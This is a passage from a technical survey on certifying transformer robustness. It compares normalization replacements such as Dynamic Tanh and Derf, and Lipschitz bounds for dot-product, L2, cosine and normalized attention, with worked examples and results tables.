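Average loss can also hide rare failures. On The Pile, a more varied text collection, the XL model without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the fine-tuned model that kept it. A very small number of sequences caused the high average, and the median loss was 1.09, close to the original GPT-2 XL's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the model was extremely overconfident on those sequences. Kanavalau and colleagues' XL model without any normalization had a loss of 2.65 on The Pile, so such failures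 are not inevitable. But they are a concern for anyone who wants guarantees about unusual inputs, because an affine layer does not limit unusually large vectors.

The final normalization has a separate role. Once a model ranks the correct token first, it can lower its training loss by making all its scores larger. Normalization just before the output prevents this, because the last vector's length then has no effect on the scores. Kanavalau and colleagues found that without this normalization, the scores grew rapidly during training unless a penalty pulled the last vector toward a fixed length.

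Keeping this one division should add little work for a verifier. If the layer has no bias and the scores are a matrix times its output, dividing by a positive σ cannot change which score is highest, so a robustness proof can omit the division. With a bias, the proof requires bounds on σ but not on 1/σ.

Kanavalau and colleagues also phased out normalization while training small models from scratch on simple children's stories. The models had eight layers and at most 30 million parameters, and removing all the divisions raised their final loss by 0.8 to 1.8 percent. This suggests the division matters mainly early in training, but nobody has shown that the same schedule works for a model with billions of parameters.

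### Replacing the layer with a curve

Zhu and colleagues plotted the outputs of trained normalization layers against their inputs and found S-shaped curves, especially in deeper layers. About 99 percent of the points lay on the nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashed the few extreme values. Their replacement, Dynamic Tanh, imitates this shape:

γ · tanh(αx) + β.

It acts on each coordinate separately. The gain γ and bias β have one entry per coordinate, as in layer normalization, and α is a single learned number for the whole layer. Chen and colleagues then compared many other curves and settled on Dynamic erf, or Derf:

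γ · erf(αx + s) + β,

where s is a learned shift and erf is the error function, another S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

| Model and measure | Standard normalization | Dynamic Tanh | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| GPT-2 Small, validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA 7B, training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 | not tested |
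| LLaMA 70B, training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 | not tested |

The largest test by far used Meta's LLaMA design. Zhu and colleagues trained models of four sizes on 200 billion tokens each, and at every size the average score on 15 language tasks was the same with and without normalization. The evidence for Derf on language comes from only one small model.

The results depend on the starting value of α. A value of 0.5 worked for most image models, but ViT-Large diverged above 0.6, and the best values for LLaMA 70B were 0.2 in attention and 0.05 elsewhere. Alekseev's theory offers an explanation. When vectors grow large, most coordinates reach the flat ends of the curve, where the gradient vanishes, but some remain in the steep middle, where the slope does not shrink as it would with division by σ. The mean squared gradient then grows roughly like the exponential of the square root of the depth.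 In the earlier comparison, going from 12 to 48 blocks multiplies it by five to six for Derf with α = 1. That is about twice the growth with layer normalization, but far below the factor of 500 when nothing replaces normalization.

Alekseev tested the prediction on vision transformers with CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. Derf models learned more slowly as depth increased, until at some depth they failed to learn, while models with layer normalization were hardly affected. With a smaller α, models could be deeper before they failed, but starting at 0.1 slowed learning considerably. These were short, single runs, so they show where training becomes fragile rather than how accurate the finished models would be. The results also fit poorly with a finding from LLaMA, where the best starting α depended on width but hardly at all on depth between 8 and 64 layers.

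*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) covers language models with 64 million to 3.78 billion parameters. With 118 million training tokens, Dynamic Tanh raised the validation loss by 10 to 28 percent, depending on model size. With one million, it lowered the smallest model's loss by 27 percent, apparently because the squashing prevented memorization. With LLaMA-style blocks, two of six runs never began to learn. All these models were trained on far less text than developers would normally use, so the results do not contradict those of Zhu and colleagues, but they show that replacing normalization with Dynamic Tanh does not always preserve accuracy.

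Some proposed remedies would undo the benefit for verification. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that Dynamic Tanh does not stop vectors from growing with depth. The paper's version divides the input of tanh by the token's own standard deviation, so the verifier again has to bound a reciprocal that depends on the input.

### How these replacements look to a verifier

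Dynamic Tanh and Derf never multiply or divide one uncertain quantity by another. They apply a function of one variable to each coordinate, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* cites methods for finding linear bounds on general activation functions, including S-shaped ones. In the previous section's four-coordinate example, standard normalization led to an upper bound of 348 for a coordinate between −0.1 and 1.1. Dynamic Tanh gives that coordinate an exact range of −0.20 to 0.98 when α = 2 (to match the example's σ of 0.5), γ = 1 and β = 0. With these settings, its output always stays between −1 and 1, however loose the bounds on its input are.

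The layer's Lipschitz constant is also simple. Luo and colleagues show that it is |α| times the largest absolute entry of γ, because the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh², is at most 1. For Derf it is about 1.13 times that product, because the slope of erf reaches 2/√π at zero. Neither layer has the tiny smoothing constant that can push the Lipschitz constant into the hundreds when a layer divides by the standard deviation.

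But nothing in ordinary training keeps α small. Zhu and colleagues found that it closely follows the reciprocal of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, taken over all tokens together. If that deviation is 0.1, α will probably end up near 10, and the layer can amplify small changes about as much as standard normalization typically would. A large α also loosens the linear bounds. For x between −1 and 1 and α = 0.5, the best linear upper bound on tanh(αx) is only 0.009 too high at x = 0. With α = 10, the curve is almost a step, and the best bound is 0.66 too high there, even though tanh never exceeds 1. A steep slope therefore brings back much of the looseness, but not the explosion.

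A designer could limit α during training. Alekseev's results suggest this would help stability up to a point, but Verma found that a larger α reduced the accuracy penalty on the larger text dataset. There may well be a trade-off between certificates and accuracy, which would have to be measured.

One of the simpler curves that Chen and colleagues tried could be more useful for proofs than Derf. It clips αx + s to the range from −1 to 1. On ViT-Base it reached 82.3 percent accuracy, the same as layer normalization and half a percentage point below Derf. An exact solver can represent its three straight pieces without approximation, and bound propagation loses no precision on coordinates that stay within one piece.

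For bound propagation on a trained model, the fixed constant of Baroni and colleagues is even better, because the layer is then affine and needs no relaxation. But unlike Dynamic Tanh and the other bounded curves, it does not confine the inputs of attention to a bounded set, which is required for dot-product attention to have a finite Lipschitz constant.

There appear to be no published certificates for transformers with Dynamic Tanh or Derf. The closest result for a model of GPT-2 size is in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026). Somani started from a modified GPT-2 Small and phased out all 25 normalization layers, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. The proof covered one small part of the network, which chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, on 1,280 listed prompts. For each prompt, it showed that the choice stays the same if every coordinate of the last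 hidden vector moves by up to 0.01. Without the final normalization, the remaining step is affine, so the certified radius is exact.

This certifies much less than the whole model, because the perturbation enters after all the attention layers. Somani also replaced the relevant attention head with a fixed program, because the products of queries and keys made the solver's formulas unmanageable at this size.

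## Why replace dot products with distances in attention?

The products of queries and keys also rule out Lipschitz certificates, the kind that needs the least computation. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrary vectors, so the certified radius is zero. They proposed replacing it with L2 attention, which scores two tokens by the distance between them and has a finite Lipschitz constant.

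### How a dot product makes attention arbitrarily steep

If three tokens are the single numbers 0, t and −t, and all weights are 1, then each token is its own query, key and value. The first token's query is 0, so its scores with all three tokens are 0. The softmax therefore gives each token a weight of 1/3, and the first output is the tokens' average, 0.

Now let t be 100 and move the first token from 0 to 0.01. Its scores become roughly 0, 1 and −1, and the weights become 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The output moves from 0 to 57.5, about 5,750 times as far as the input.

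For an infinitely small move, this factor is the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token:

(1 + 2t²)/3.

It is 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases. The term 2t²/3 is the variance of the three tokens. The further apart the other tokens are, the more a small shift in the weights moves the average.

The general proof has the same structure. The derivative of each output with respect to its own token contains the attention-weighted covariance of all the tokens. If a token is zero, it attends uniformly to all tokens wherever they are, so the others can spread out without losing weight, and the covariance can grow without bound. The result holds for every ℓp norm. Adding a bias to the queries and keys does not help in general, because some other token then has a query of zero.

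The steep region can be very small. With t = 10, the derivative is 67 when the first token is 0 but only about 0.75 when it is 0.5, because almost all the attention is then on the token at 10. Testing at typical inputs could easily miss such a region, but a certificate must account for it if it lies inside the ball.

### Scoring by distance

L2 attention replaces the score q_i · k_j / √d with

−‖q_i − k_j‖² / √d,

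where d is again the length of a query vector. The softmax stays. In the example, the scores are −(x_i − x_j)², and the derivative becomes

(1 + 4t²e^(−t²)) / (1 + 2e^(−t²)).

| t | Derivative with dot products | Derivative with distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.0 |

With distances, the derivative peaks at about 1.65, near t = 1.35. Distant tokens can no longer make it large, because their weight falls like e^(−t²) while their effect on the variance grows only like t². At short distances, L2 attention can be slightly steeper than dot-product attention, as the first row shows.

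The two scores are closely related. Expanding the square gives

−‖q_i − k_j‖² = 2 q_i · k_j − ‖q_i‖² − ‖k_j‖².

The term ‖q_i‖² is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving a doubled dot product with a penalty on long keys. If all queries and keys have length 1, the penalty is also constant and the two kinds of attention differ only by a factor on the scores, as *EcoTransformer* (2025) points out. Cosine attention normalizes queries and keys this way. The identity also means that L2 attention takes little extra computation, since it needs the same matrix products plus the lengths of the vectors. One training epoch of a five-layer model took Kim and colleagues 115 seconds with L2 attention and 110 with dot products.

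Changing the score is not enough to make the Lipschitz constant finite. The layer also needs two other changes.

**The same matrix for queries and keys.** Suppose tokens are again single numbers, but the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 1. If the tokens are 10 and 30, the first token's query is 20, halfway between the keys 10 and 30. Each token gets an attention weight of 1/2, and the output is 20. Moving the second token from 30 to 29.9 brings its key closer to the query, which raises its attention weight to 0.88 and the output to 27.5. For tokens s and 3s, the derivative of the first output with respect to the second token is 1/2 − s², so its magnitude again grows without bound as s increases.

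The problem is that a query can be equally far from several keys that are far from each other. If the matrices W^Q and W^K are equal, each query is at distance zero from its own token's key, so a distant token gets a tiny attention weight. Equal matrices do not fix dot-product attention, since the example with 0, t and −t already used them.

**A changed value projection.** A query has fewer coordinates than a token, so the scores cannot detect some differences between tokens. Two tokens could be close in the directions that matter for the score and very far apart in another direction. A small change in the weights would then move the output a long way. Kim and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the tokens by an extra matrix before the usual value matrix W^V. For one head, the output is

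P X A W^V, with A = W^Q (W^Q)ᵀ / √d.

X contains one token per row and P contains the attention weights. The model computes this for each head, joins the results and multiplies them by an output matrix W^O, as in standard attention. The values are now the queries, X W^Q, multiplied by a d × d matrix, so a head can pass on only information that its scores also use. Kim and colleagues expect the extra matrix to do little harm because W^V remains unconstrained.

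### How large the constant is

The proof limits the average squared distance from a token to all the others, weighted by attention and measured on the scale of the scores. In the worst case all the other tokens are equally far away, close enough to keep some weight and far enough to matter. For N tokens this average can't exceed the number c that solves

c · e^(c+1) = N − 1.

c grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm of N. For a single head, the Lipschitz constant is then at most

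- (4c + 1/√d) times the norms of the weight matrices, in the ℓ∞ norm
- √(N/d) · (4c + 1) times the norms of the weight matrices, in the ℓ2 norm

In the ℓ2 norm, the weights contribute a factor of ‖W^Q‖² · ‖W^V‖ · ‖W^O‖ to the bound, where each norm is the largest singular value. The printed theorem omits the square on ‖W^Q‖, but the proof includes it, and the square also matches how the layer responds to rescaling W^Q. The table shows the bounds for d = 64 when this factor is 1.

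| Tokens N | c | ℓ∞ bound | ℓ2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.31 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| 512 | 3.88 | 15.6 | 46.7 |
| 4,096 | 5.60 | 22.5 | 187 |

Neither bound depends on the size of the inputs. The ℓ∞ bound grows slowly with N, but the ℓ2 bound is 18 times as large for a sequence 64 times as long. At 4,096 tokens, a margin of 2 would certify a radius of less than 0.008 through this one layer.

The ℓ∞ bound seems reasonably tight. For three scalar tokens with unit weights, the bound is 2.85, and in the example with 0, t and −t, the absolute derivatives of the first output with respect to the three tokens sum to as much as 2.29. Kim and colleagues also used scalar tokens and unit weights to search for steep inputs at lengths from 100 to 1,000, running gradient ascent on the derivatives from 50 random inputs per length. The largest values they found stayed below the bound but grew with length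 at almost the same rate, so any improvement to the bound would probably be in the constant factor.

For the ℓ2 norm, the search suggested growth like log N, slower than the bound's √N · log N. Either the bound gets looser as sequences get longer, or the search missed the worst inputs, which were harder to find in this norm. The same method applied to dot-product attention found ever larger derivatives, as the theorem predicts.

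### What the change costs a language model

Kim and colleagues wanted a finite Lipschitz constant to build invertible networks. A residual layer x + f(x) is invertible if f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. One can then recover x from the output y by starting with any guess and repeatedly replacing it with y − f(guess).

Researchers tested whether they could recover an attention layer's input from its output after multiplying the attention branch by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The layers had 8 heads and random weights, and each sequence had 64 tokens, including one zero token, the case used to prove that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz bound. Recovery failed for dot-product attention but worked for L2 attention when the factor was small enough. To guarantee invertibility, the researchers divided the output of L2 attention by the ℓ∞ bound on its Lipschitz constant. This division also helps with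 certificates because it limits the attention branch's Lipschitz constant to 1.

They then trained character-level language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences, and introduced the changes one at a time. Replacing dot products with distances hardly affected the loss. Using the same matrix for queries and keys raised it slightly, and dividing by the bound raised it noticeably for a given number of layers.

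Using one matrix instead of two also removes parameters. To test whether this caused the loss, Kim and colleagues doubled the width of the shared matrix, which restored the original number of parameters but did not help. One likely reason for the loss is that every token now scores highest with itself, so no other token can receive more than half of its attention. A head that needs to copy information from one earlier position therefore has to mix it with information from the current token.

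The next table shows the test loss for models trained at a fixed learning rate. Lower is better.

| Layers | Dot-product attention | L2 attention, shared matrix | L2 attention divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
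| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

With two layers, the shared matrix clearly hurts performance. From six layers on, the difference almost disappears, and L2 attention trains stably at depths where dot-product attention fails. The model divided by its bound needs 16 layers to come close to the others with six or eight. Each figure is the lowest test loss reached during training, which makes all the models look somewhat better than they are, so differences of 0.01 mean little. Dot-product models also do better with a carefully tuned learning-rate schedule, and people train them with far more than 10 layers.

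The task was small, and the experiment constrained only the attention branches. It gave no robustness certificates because the rest of the network could still greatly amplify small changes in its input. *Attentive Contractive Flow with Lipschitz-constrained Self-Attention* (2021) used L2 attention with a shared matrix in invertible models of images, where every pixel position is a token. Image classifiers that use L2 attention give better evidence on robustness.

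The effect of L2 attention on bound propagation is less clear. Each term of the score is a squared difference, which needs a relaxation in only one variable, whereas each term of a dot product multiplies two uncertain quantities. The weighted sum of the values still multiplies uncertain quantities in both designs. Kim and colleagues did not test any bound-propagation verifier.

### Real inputs are bounded

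The main objection to this argument is that real inputs are bounded. Pixels have a fixed range, and a language model has a finite vocabulary. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) therefore regards the restriction to bounded inputs as unimportant in practice. Dot-product attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set.

Kim and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful, and that each attention layer's set of inputs is different and depends on the layers before it. Whether dot-product attention is good enough for certificates therefore depends on how large its constant is on realistic input sets.

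Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, answered this for inputs whose tokens all have length at most R. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of one head is at most

√3 · ‖W^V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4N + 1) + N),

where A is now the product of the query and key matrices divided by √d. For long sequences this grows like the square root of N, and for large tokens like the square of R. The growth with N is unavoidable in the worst case. If most tokens attend mainly to one token, moving that token by 1 moves most of the N outputs by about 1, and the whole change has a length of about √N. Castin and colleagues proved a lower bound of √(N − 1)/2 (with the value matrix set to the identity) that holds up to a length exponential in R². For trained BERT and GPT-2 models, that length is far beyond any real text.

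They also measured the local constant, the steepness at one particular input, on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT it grew roughly like N^(1/4), so it was 2 to 3 times as large for the longest passages as for the shortest. On inputs they constructed to be steep, it grew like √N. In pretrained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than √N on ordinary text, apparently because the token vectors in longer passages were also larger after normalization.

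Another of their results seems to favor dot-product attention, but its exceptions matter for certification. If the tokens keep their directions but all become very long, the local constant stops growing with R for almost every input, because each token ends up attending to just one other token. The exceptions are inputs with ties, such as the zero token in the opening example. A randomly drawn input has zero probability of having a tie, but a certificate covers a whole ball of inputs, which can contain a tie even if its center is far from one.

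Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the local constant using the attention weights. Their bound contains the factor by which the softmax amplifies small changes in its scores. This factor is at most 1/2 and gets close to zero when one token has nearly all the weight or when many tokens share it equally. In principle the bound can grow faster with N than that of Castin and colleagues, but it was tighter when Yudin and colleagues measured it on a large vision transformer. They also penalized the softmax factor during training, which improved robustness against attacks on small image datasets. To turn the bound into a certificate, a verifier would have to bound the attention weights over the whole ball, because weights that make the factor small at the center can change elsewhere in the ball.

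### A bound without the sequence length

The factor √N comes from adding up the movements of all tokens. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, a paper first posted in February 2026, measures only the token that moves furthest. Attention outputs are weighted averages of values, so if the weights stay fixed, no output can move further than the value that moves most. The effect of changing weights depends on the size of the tokens but not on their number. For tokens whose coordinates have a root mean square of at most B, the Lipschitz constant of the layer is at most

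‖W^O‖ · Σ ‖W^V‖ · (1 + 2DB² · ‖W^Q‖ · ‖W^K‖ / √d),

where D is the number of coordinates per token and the sum runs over the heads.

Emadi notes that converting between this norm and the ℓ2 norm of the whole sequence can introduce a factor of √N, but for many classifiers it should not. A perturbation of total ℓ2 length ε moves no single token by more than ε. If the classifier computes its scores from one token, or from the average of all tokens, the vector it uses moves by at most ε times the constant, regardless of sequence length.

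These bounds can be compared on the opening example, where the true steepness at the input tokens 0, 10 and −10 is 67.

| Bound | Inputs covered | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yudin and colleagues | This input only | 134 |
| Castin and colleagues | All tokens between −10 and 10 | 625 |
| Emadi (furthest-moving token) | All tokens between −10 and 10 | 201 |

With 300 tokens in the same range, the bound of Castin and colleagues rises to about 6,000, while Emadi's remains 201. Castin and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on the number of tokens, for a setting that treats the tokens as a distribution, but it grows exponentially with R². Luo and colleagues list another bound for the local constant, which grows with the square of N and is 4,800 for the three tokens.

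Even Emadi's length-free bound is large for layers of realistic size. BERT has 768 coordinates per token and 12 heads with d = 64. If B and all the weight norms are 1, the bound is 12 · (1 + 192), or 2,316. Only 12 of this comes from the values, and the rest from changes in the attention weights. In the same case, the bound of Castin and colleagues for 512 tokens is about 90,000.

Using the actual attention weights would not improve Emadi's bound much. The general bound assumes that softmax is as sensitive as it can be, which happens when some group of tokens holds half the weight. In three short training runs of a 774-million-parameter model, attention became much more concentrated, and the average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174. The median sensitivity still stayed above 99 percent of its maximum in every layer Emadi sampled. Some rows of attention weights became much less sensitive,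 but the bound depends on the most sensitive row.

### Normalization supplies the bound on the inputs

All these results for dot-product attention need a limit R on the size of the tokens, which standard layer normalization provides. With gain and bias included, the root mean square of a normalized token is at most the largest absolute gain plus the largest absolute bias. Castin and colleagues point out that R therefore depends only on the normalization's parameters. This is true whether the normalization comes before attention or after the preceding residual addition.

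Variance-free normalization is easy to certify, but it removes the limit on token size that makes dot-product attention Lipschitz. If a token is ten times as large before the normalization layer, it is also ten times as large after it (apart from the bias), and the bound for dot-product attention becomes up to 100 times as large.

One could instead track the size of the tokens from the input onward. This gives a finite bound because the input is bounded, but the bound grows quickly. If every branch can produce an output as large as its input, each residual addition can double the size of a token and quadruple the bound for the next attention layer.

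Keeping the division in normalization also makes the Lipschitz bound much larger. If standard normalization has a Lipschitz constant of 316, as in the earlier example, following it with a BERT-size attention layer gives a bound of 316 × 2,316, or about 730,000.

This conflict affects certificates based on Lipschitz constants. Bound propagation computes the range of every query and key inside the ball, so it doesn't need a limit that holds for all inputs. Shi and colleagues could therefore certify small models that combined variance-free normalization with dot-product attention.

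For Lipschitz certificates, L2 attention resolves the conflict because its constant does not depend on token size. It can directly follow variance-free normalization, but it requires the shared matrix, and its bound grows with sequence length. Another option is to keep dot products and limit token size with the bounded curves from the previous section. Kim and colleagues had suggested passing the inputs of attention through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, but warned that gradients could vanish at its flat ends. Dynamic Tanh, a layer of this kind, limits token size as strictly as standard normalization with the same gain and bias. With α = 1 and a gain of 1, its Lipschitz constant is 1 instead of 316, and the bound for the BERT-size layer would then be 2,316. That is still too large for a useful certificate through several layers, so a designer who keeps dot products would also have to make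 the weight matrices small.

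## Which other forms of attention have a bounded Lipschitz constant?

L2 attention gets a finite Lipschitz constant by changing how the layer scores a pair of tokens. Three other designs bound the constant while keeping dot products. LipsFormer limits the lengths of queries, keys and values, Lipschitz normalization limits the size of the scores, and gradient-step attention makes the attention branch a small gradient descent step that cannot increase the distance between two queries. None of the papers that introduced these designs computed a certificate.

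When an input changes slightly, the output of attention moves for two reasons: the values move, and the attention weights change. Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, bound the steepness at a given input by one term for each reason:

‖P‖ + √2 · (length of the longest token) · (steepness of the scores).

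Here ‖P‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared attention weights. For n tokens and m outputs, it lies between √(m/n), when every output attends equally to all tokens, and √m, when every output attends to a single token, so the first term is bounded. The second term is unbounded for dot-product attention, because longer token vectors also make the scores change faster.

### Limiting the vectors: LipsFormer

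Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, replaced every part of a vision transformer that had no finite Lipschitz constant. Their scaled cosine similarity attention first shortens each query, key and value to a length of at most 1. For a token x, the query is

q = xW^Q / √(‖xW^Q‖² + ε_c),

and the formulas for k and v are the same with W^K and W^V. The small constant ε_c prevents division by zero. The output for token i is then

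ν · Σ_j P_ij v_j, where P = softmax(τ q_i · k_j).

The numbers ν and τ are fixed or learned. Qi and colleagues set τ to 12, because scores between −1 and 1 would leave the attention weights almost equal.

Normalizing queries and keys limits the scores, but the values must be normalized too, for the same reason that L2 attention needs a changed value projection. Qi and colleagues point out that Swin V2, an earlier vision transformer with cosine attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it does not normalize the values. Unlike L2 attention, their design allows different matrices for queries and keys.

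For N tokens, they prove that the constant of one head in the ℓ2 norm is at most

(ν/√ε_c) · (2N(N − 1)τ‖W^K‖ + 2(N − 1)τ‖W^Q‖ + 2N‖W^V‖).

This bound is finite but very large. With 64 tokens, τ = 12, ε_c = 0.00001, and ν and all the weight norms equal to 1, it is 31 million, while the corresponding bound for L2 attention was 10.2.

Much of this is looseness in the proof. The factor N² appears because the proof adds up the largest possible effect of every token on every other. Emadi's argument from the previous section, which follows only the token that moves furthest, also works here and gives

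(ν/√ε_c) · (τ‖W^Q‖ + τ‖W^K‖ + ‖W^V‖),

or about 7,900 for the same settings at any sequence length. But no proof can remove the factor 1/√ε_c. In the earlier example with the tokens 0, t and −t, the steepness of cosine attention at the first token is about (2τ + 1)/(3√ε_c), which is 2,600 here whether t is 10 or 100. Dot-product attention is less steep than that until t reaches about 63.

Dividing a vector by its length is almost the same operation as dividing a centred vector by its standard deviation, and it is just as steep near zero. LipsFormer moves this division from normalization to attention, where it is applied once to each query, key and value and would cause the same problem for a bound-propagation verifier. Increasing ε_c to 1 would reduce the bound from 7,900 to 25, but vectors much shorter than 1 would then stay short, so attention would distinguish less between them. Qi and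 colleagues did not vary ε_c in their comparisons.

### The rest of LipsFormer

LipsFormer replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm, which computes

γ · D/(D − 1) · (x − μ) + β,

where D is the number of coordinates per token and γ and β are the learned gain and bias. Apart from the factor D/(D − 1), this is variance-free normalization. Shi and colleagues had dropped the division three years earlier because it made a verifier's bounds explode. Qi and colleagues arrived at the same change from the derivative of layer normalization, because its factor 1/σ can make gradients explode or almost vanish during training.

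They added the factor D/(D − 1) to offset a contraction they attributed to subtracting the mean. The factor is a small disadvantage for certificates, since subtracting the mean already has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. In their smallest CSwin model, which has 25 blocks with two CenterNorm layers each, the factors multiply to about 1.26, which would shrink a certified radius by a fifth unless the gains offset this.

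The other two changes concern the weights and the residual additions. Spectral initialization divides each starting weight matrix by its largest singular value, so every convolution and feed-forward matrix begins with a constant of 1. Weighted residual branches compute x + α · f(x), where α is a learned vector with small starting values. If the network has M branches, each with a constant of at most κ, and every entry of α is 1/M, then the whole stack has a constant of at most

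(1 + κ/M)^M ≤ e^κ.

With κ = 1, this is below 2.72 at any depth, compared with almost 17 million for 24 ordinary residual additions. But the bound depends heavily on κ. It is 22,000 at κ = 10, and cosine attention with a small ε_c can have a constant in the thousands.

The bound also applies only to the start of training. Qi and colleagues suggest keeping α and the gains within a fixed range throughout, but they did not do so in these experiments, and α grew before it leveled off. Their aim was stable training without warmup, the usual practice of starting with a very low learning rate. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (Qi, Wang and Zhang, 2023) has the same goal and reports that training often becomes unstable just as a network's Lipschitz constant rises quickly. Brau and colleagues consider such transformers better suited to stable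 training than to certification.

Qi and colleagues built LipsFormer on Swin and CSwin, two vision transformers that restrict attention to parts of the image. It achieved good accuracy after 300 epochs of training on ImageNet.

| Size | Swin | LipsFormer based on Swin | CSwin | LipsFormer based on CSwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 81.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Small | 83.0% | 83.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
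| Base | 83.5% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 84.6% |

These gains are weak evidence that a bounded Lipschitz constant improves accuracy, because LipsFormer also has extra convolutions. In 100-epoch runs of the tiny CSwin version, accuracy was 80.7 percent without the convolutions and 81.6 percent with them. This 0.9-point difference is as large as the tiny model's lead over CSwin.

The same short runs are more informative about the individual replacements. The model diverged with dot-product attention and reached 81.3 percent with L2 attention, 0.3 points below cosine attention. It failed to converge with standard layer normalization and reached 80.3 percent without any normalization, 1.3 points below CenterNorm. So a 25-block image classifier can train from scratch without dividing by the standard deviation if other parts of the network keep the vectors from growing too large. Training also depended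 on the residual weights α, which worked with starting values between 0.1 and 0.3 but led to divergence at 0.4.

### Limiting the scores: Lipschitz normalization

Dasoulas and colleagues leave the queries, keys and values as they are and divide the scores by a number computed from the whole input. For a transformer, the score of tokens i and j becomes

q_i · k_j / max(uv, uw, vw),

where u is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all queries, v is the length of the longest key, and w is the length of the longest value. Making all the tokens ten times as long therefore leaves the scores unchanged.

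The division controls both terms of the bound at the start of this section. No score can exceed 1 in magnitude, so no output can concentrate on one token out of many, and ‖P‖ stays near its minimum. The scores also become less steep in proportion to the length of the inputs, which cancels the growth in the second term. As a function of the queries, keys and values together, one head has a constant of at most

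e^√3 · √(m/n) + 2√6

in the ℓ2 norm of the whole sequence. In a transformer m equals n, and the bound is 10.6 for any sequence length and any input size. In the example with the tokens 0, t and −t, the steepness at the first token is 0.80 for every t.

For several heads, the bound is 11 times the norm of the output matrix, times the square root of the summed squared norms of the heads' input matrices. With 12 heads and all these norms equal to 1, the bound is 38. Emadi's bound for a layer of similar size with ordinary dot-product attention was 2,316.

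However, this form of attention can hardly select anything in a long sequence. The value u is computed from all queries together, so it grows with the number of queries. If all n queries have the same length, no score can exceed 1/√n. With 64 tokens, the limit is 0.125, and the most favored token gets at most 2.0 percent of the attention, compared with 1.6 percent if all tokens shared it equally. A head that has to copy information from one particular word could not work this way.

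This problem did not arise in the tests because they used graphs, where each node attends only to its neighbors. Dasoulas and colleagues tested graph transformers and graph attention networks on node classification, such as predicting a paper's topic from its place in a citation network. In graph attention networks, the query is a learned parameter instead of an input, so they can use a simpler formula that divides the score by the product of the query matrix's norm and the length of the longest neighbor vector.

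Without the normalization, gradients in a 20-layer graph attention network reached a magnitude of about 10⁸. The table shows test accuracy on two citation networks, Cora and PubMed.

| Graph attention network | Cora, 15 layers | Cora, 30 layers | PubMed, 15 layers | PubMed, 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores | 38.2% | 29.5% | 68.9% | 28.2% |
| Normalized scores | 79.4% | 69.3% | 76.4% | 67.2% |

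Shallow networks are enough for these tasks in their usual form. A two-layer network with ordinary scores reaches 82.3 percent accuracy on Cora, and the best network with normalized scores reaches 83.1 percent with five layers. Depth helps when the unlabeled nodes have lost all their attributes and information must travel further. In that setting, normalization raised the best accuracy from 65.3 to 75.3 percent on Cora and from 63.1 to 73.3 percent on PubMed.

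Successful training at this depth does not imply useful certificates. The bound for a single layer of such a network is always above 2.8, even before including the weight matrices, so the product over 30 layers is more than 10¹³. Bound propagation would not benefit either, because every score now depends on a quotient whose denominator varies with the whole input.

### Limiting the step: attention as gradient descent

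The designs so far leave the residual addition x + g(x) with a constant of up to 1 + L_g. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, choose a g for which the sum can have a constant of 1. If x is the token being updated and y_1, …, y_N are the tokens it attends to, their attention layer computes

x − η · Σ_j p_j A y_j, with p_j proportional to exp(x · A y_j).

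This is ordinary dot-product attention with two restrictions. The matrix A, which combines queries and keys, also serves as the value matrix, and the layer subtracts the result instead of adding it. The sum is then exactly the gradient with respect to x of

λ(x) = log( (1/N) · Σ_j exp(x · A y_j) ),

which is a convex function, shaped like a valley. The layer therefore moves x a short way downhill. In the language of differential equations, it is an explicit Euler step of size η along the negative gradient flow of λ, the path of steepest descent.

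Two points that both move downhill on a convex function do not get further apart unless the step is so long that they overshoot. The derivative of the layer with respect to x is the identity minus η times the attention-weighted covariance of the vectors A y_j. This is the same covariance that makes dot-product attention arbitrarily steep, but here it has a minus sign. It can't exceed the largest value of ‖A y‖², so the derivative stays between −1 and 1 in every direction if

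η ≤ 2 / max ‖A y‖².

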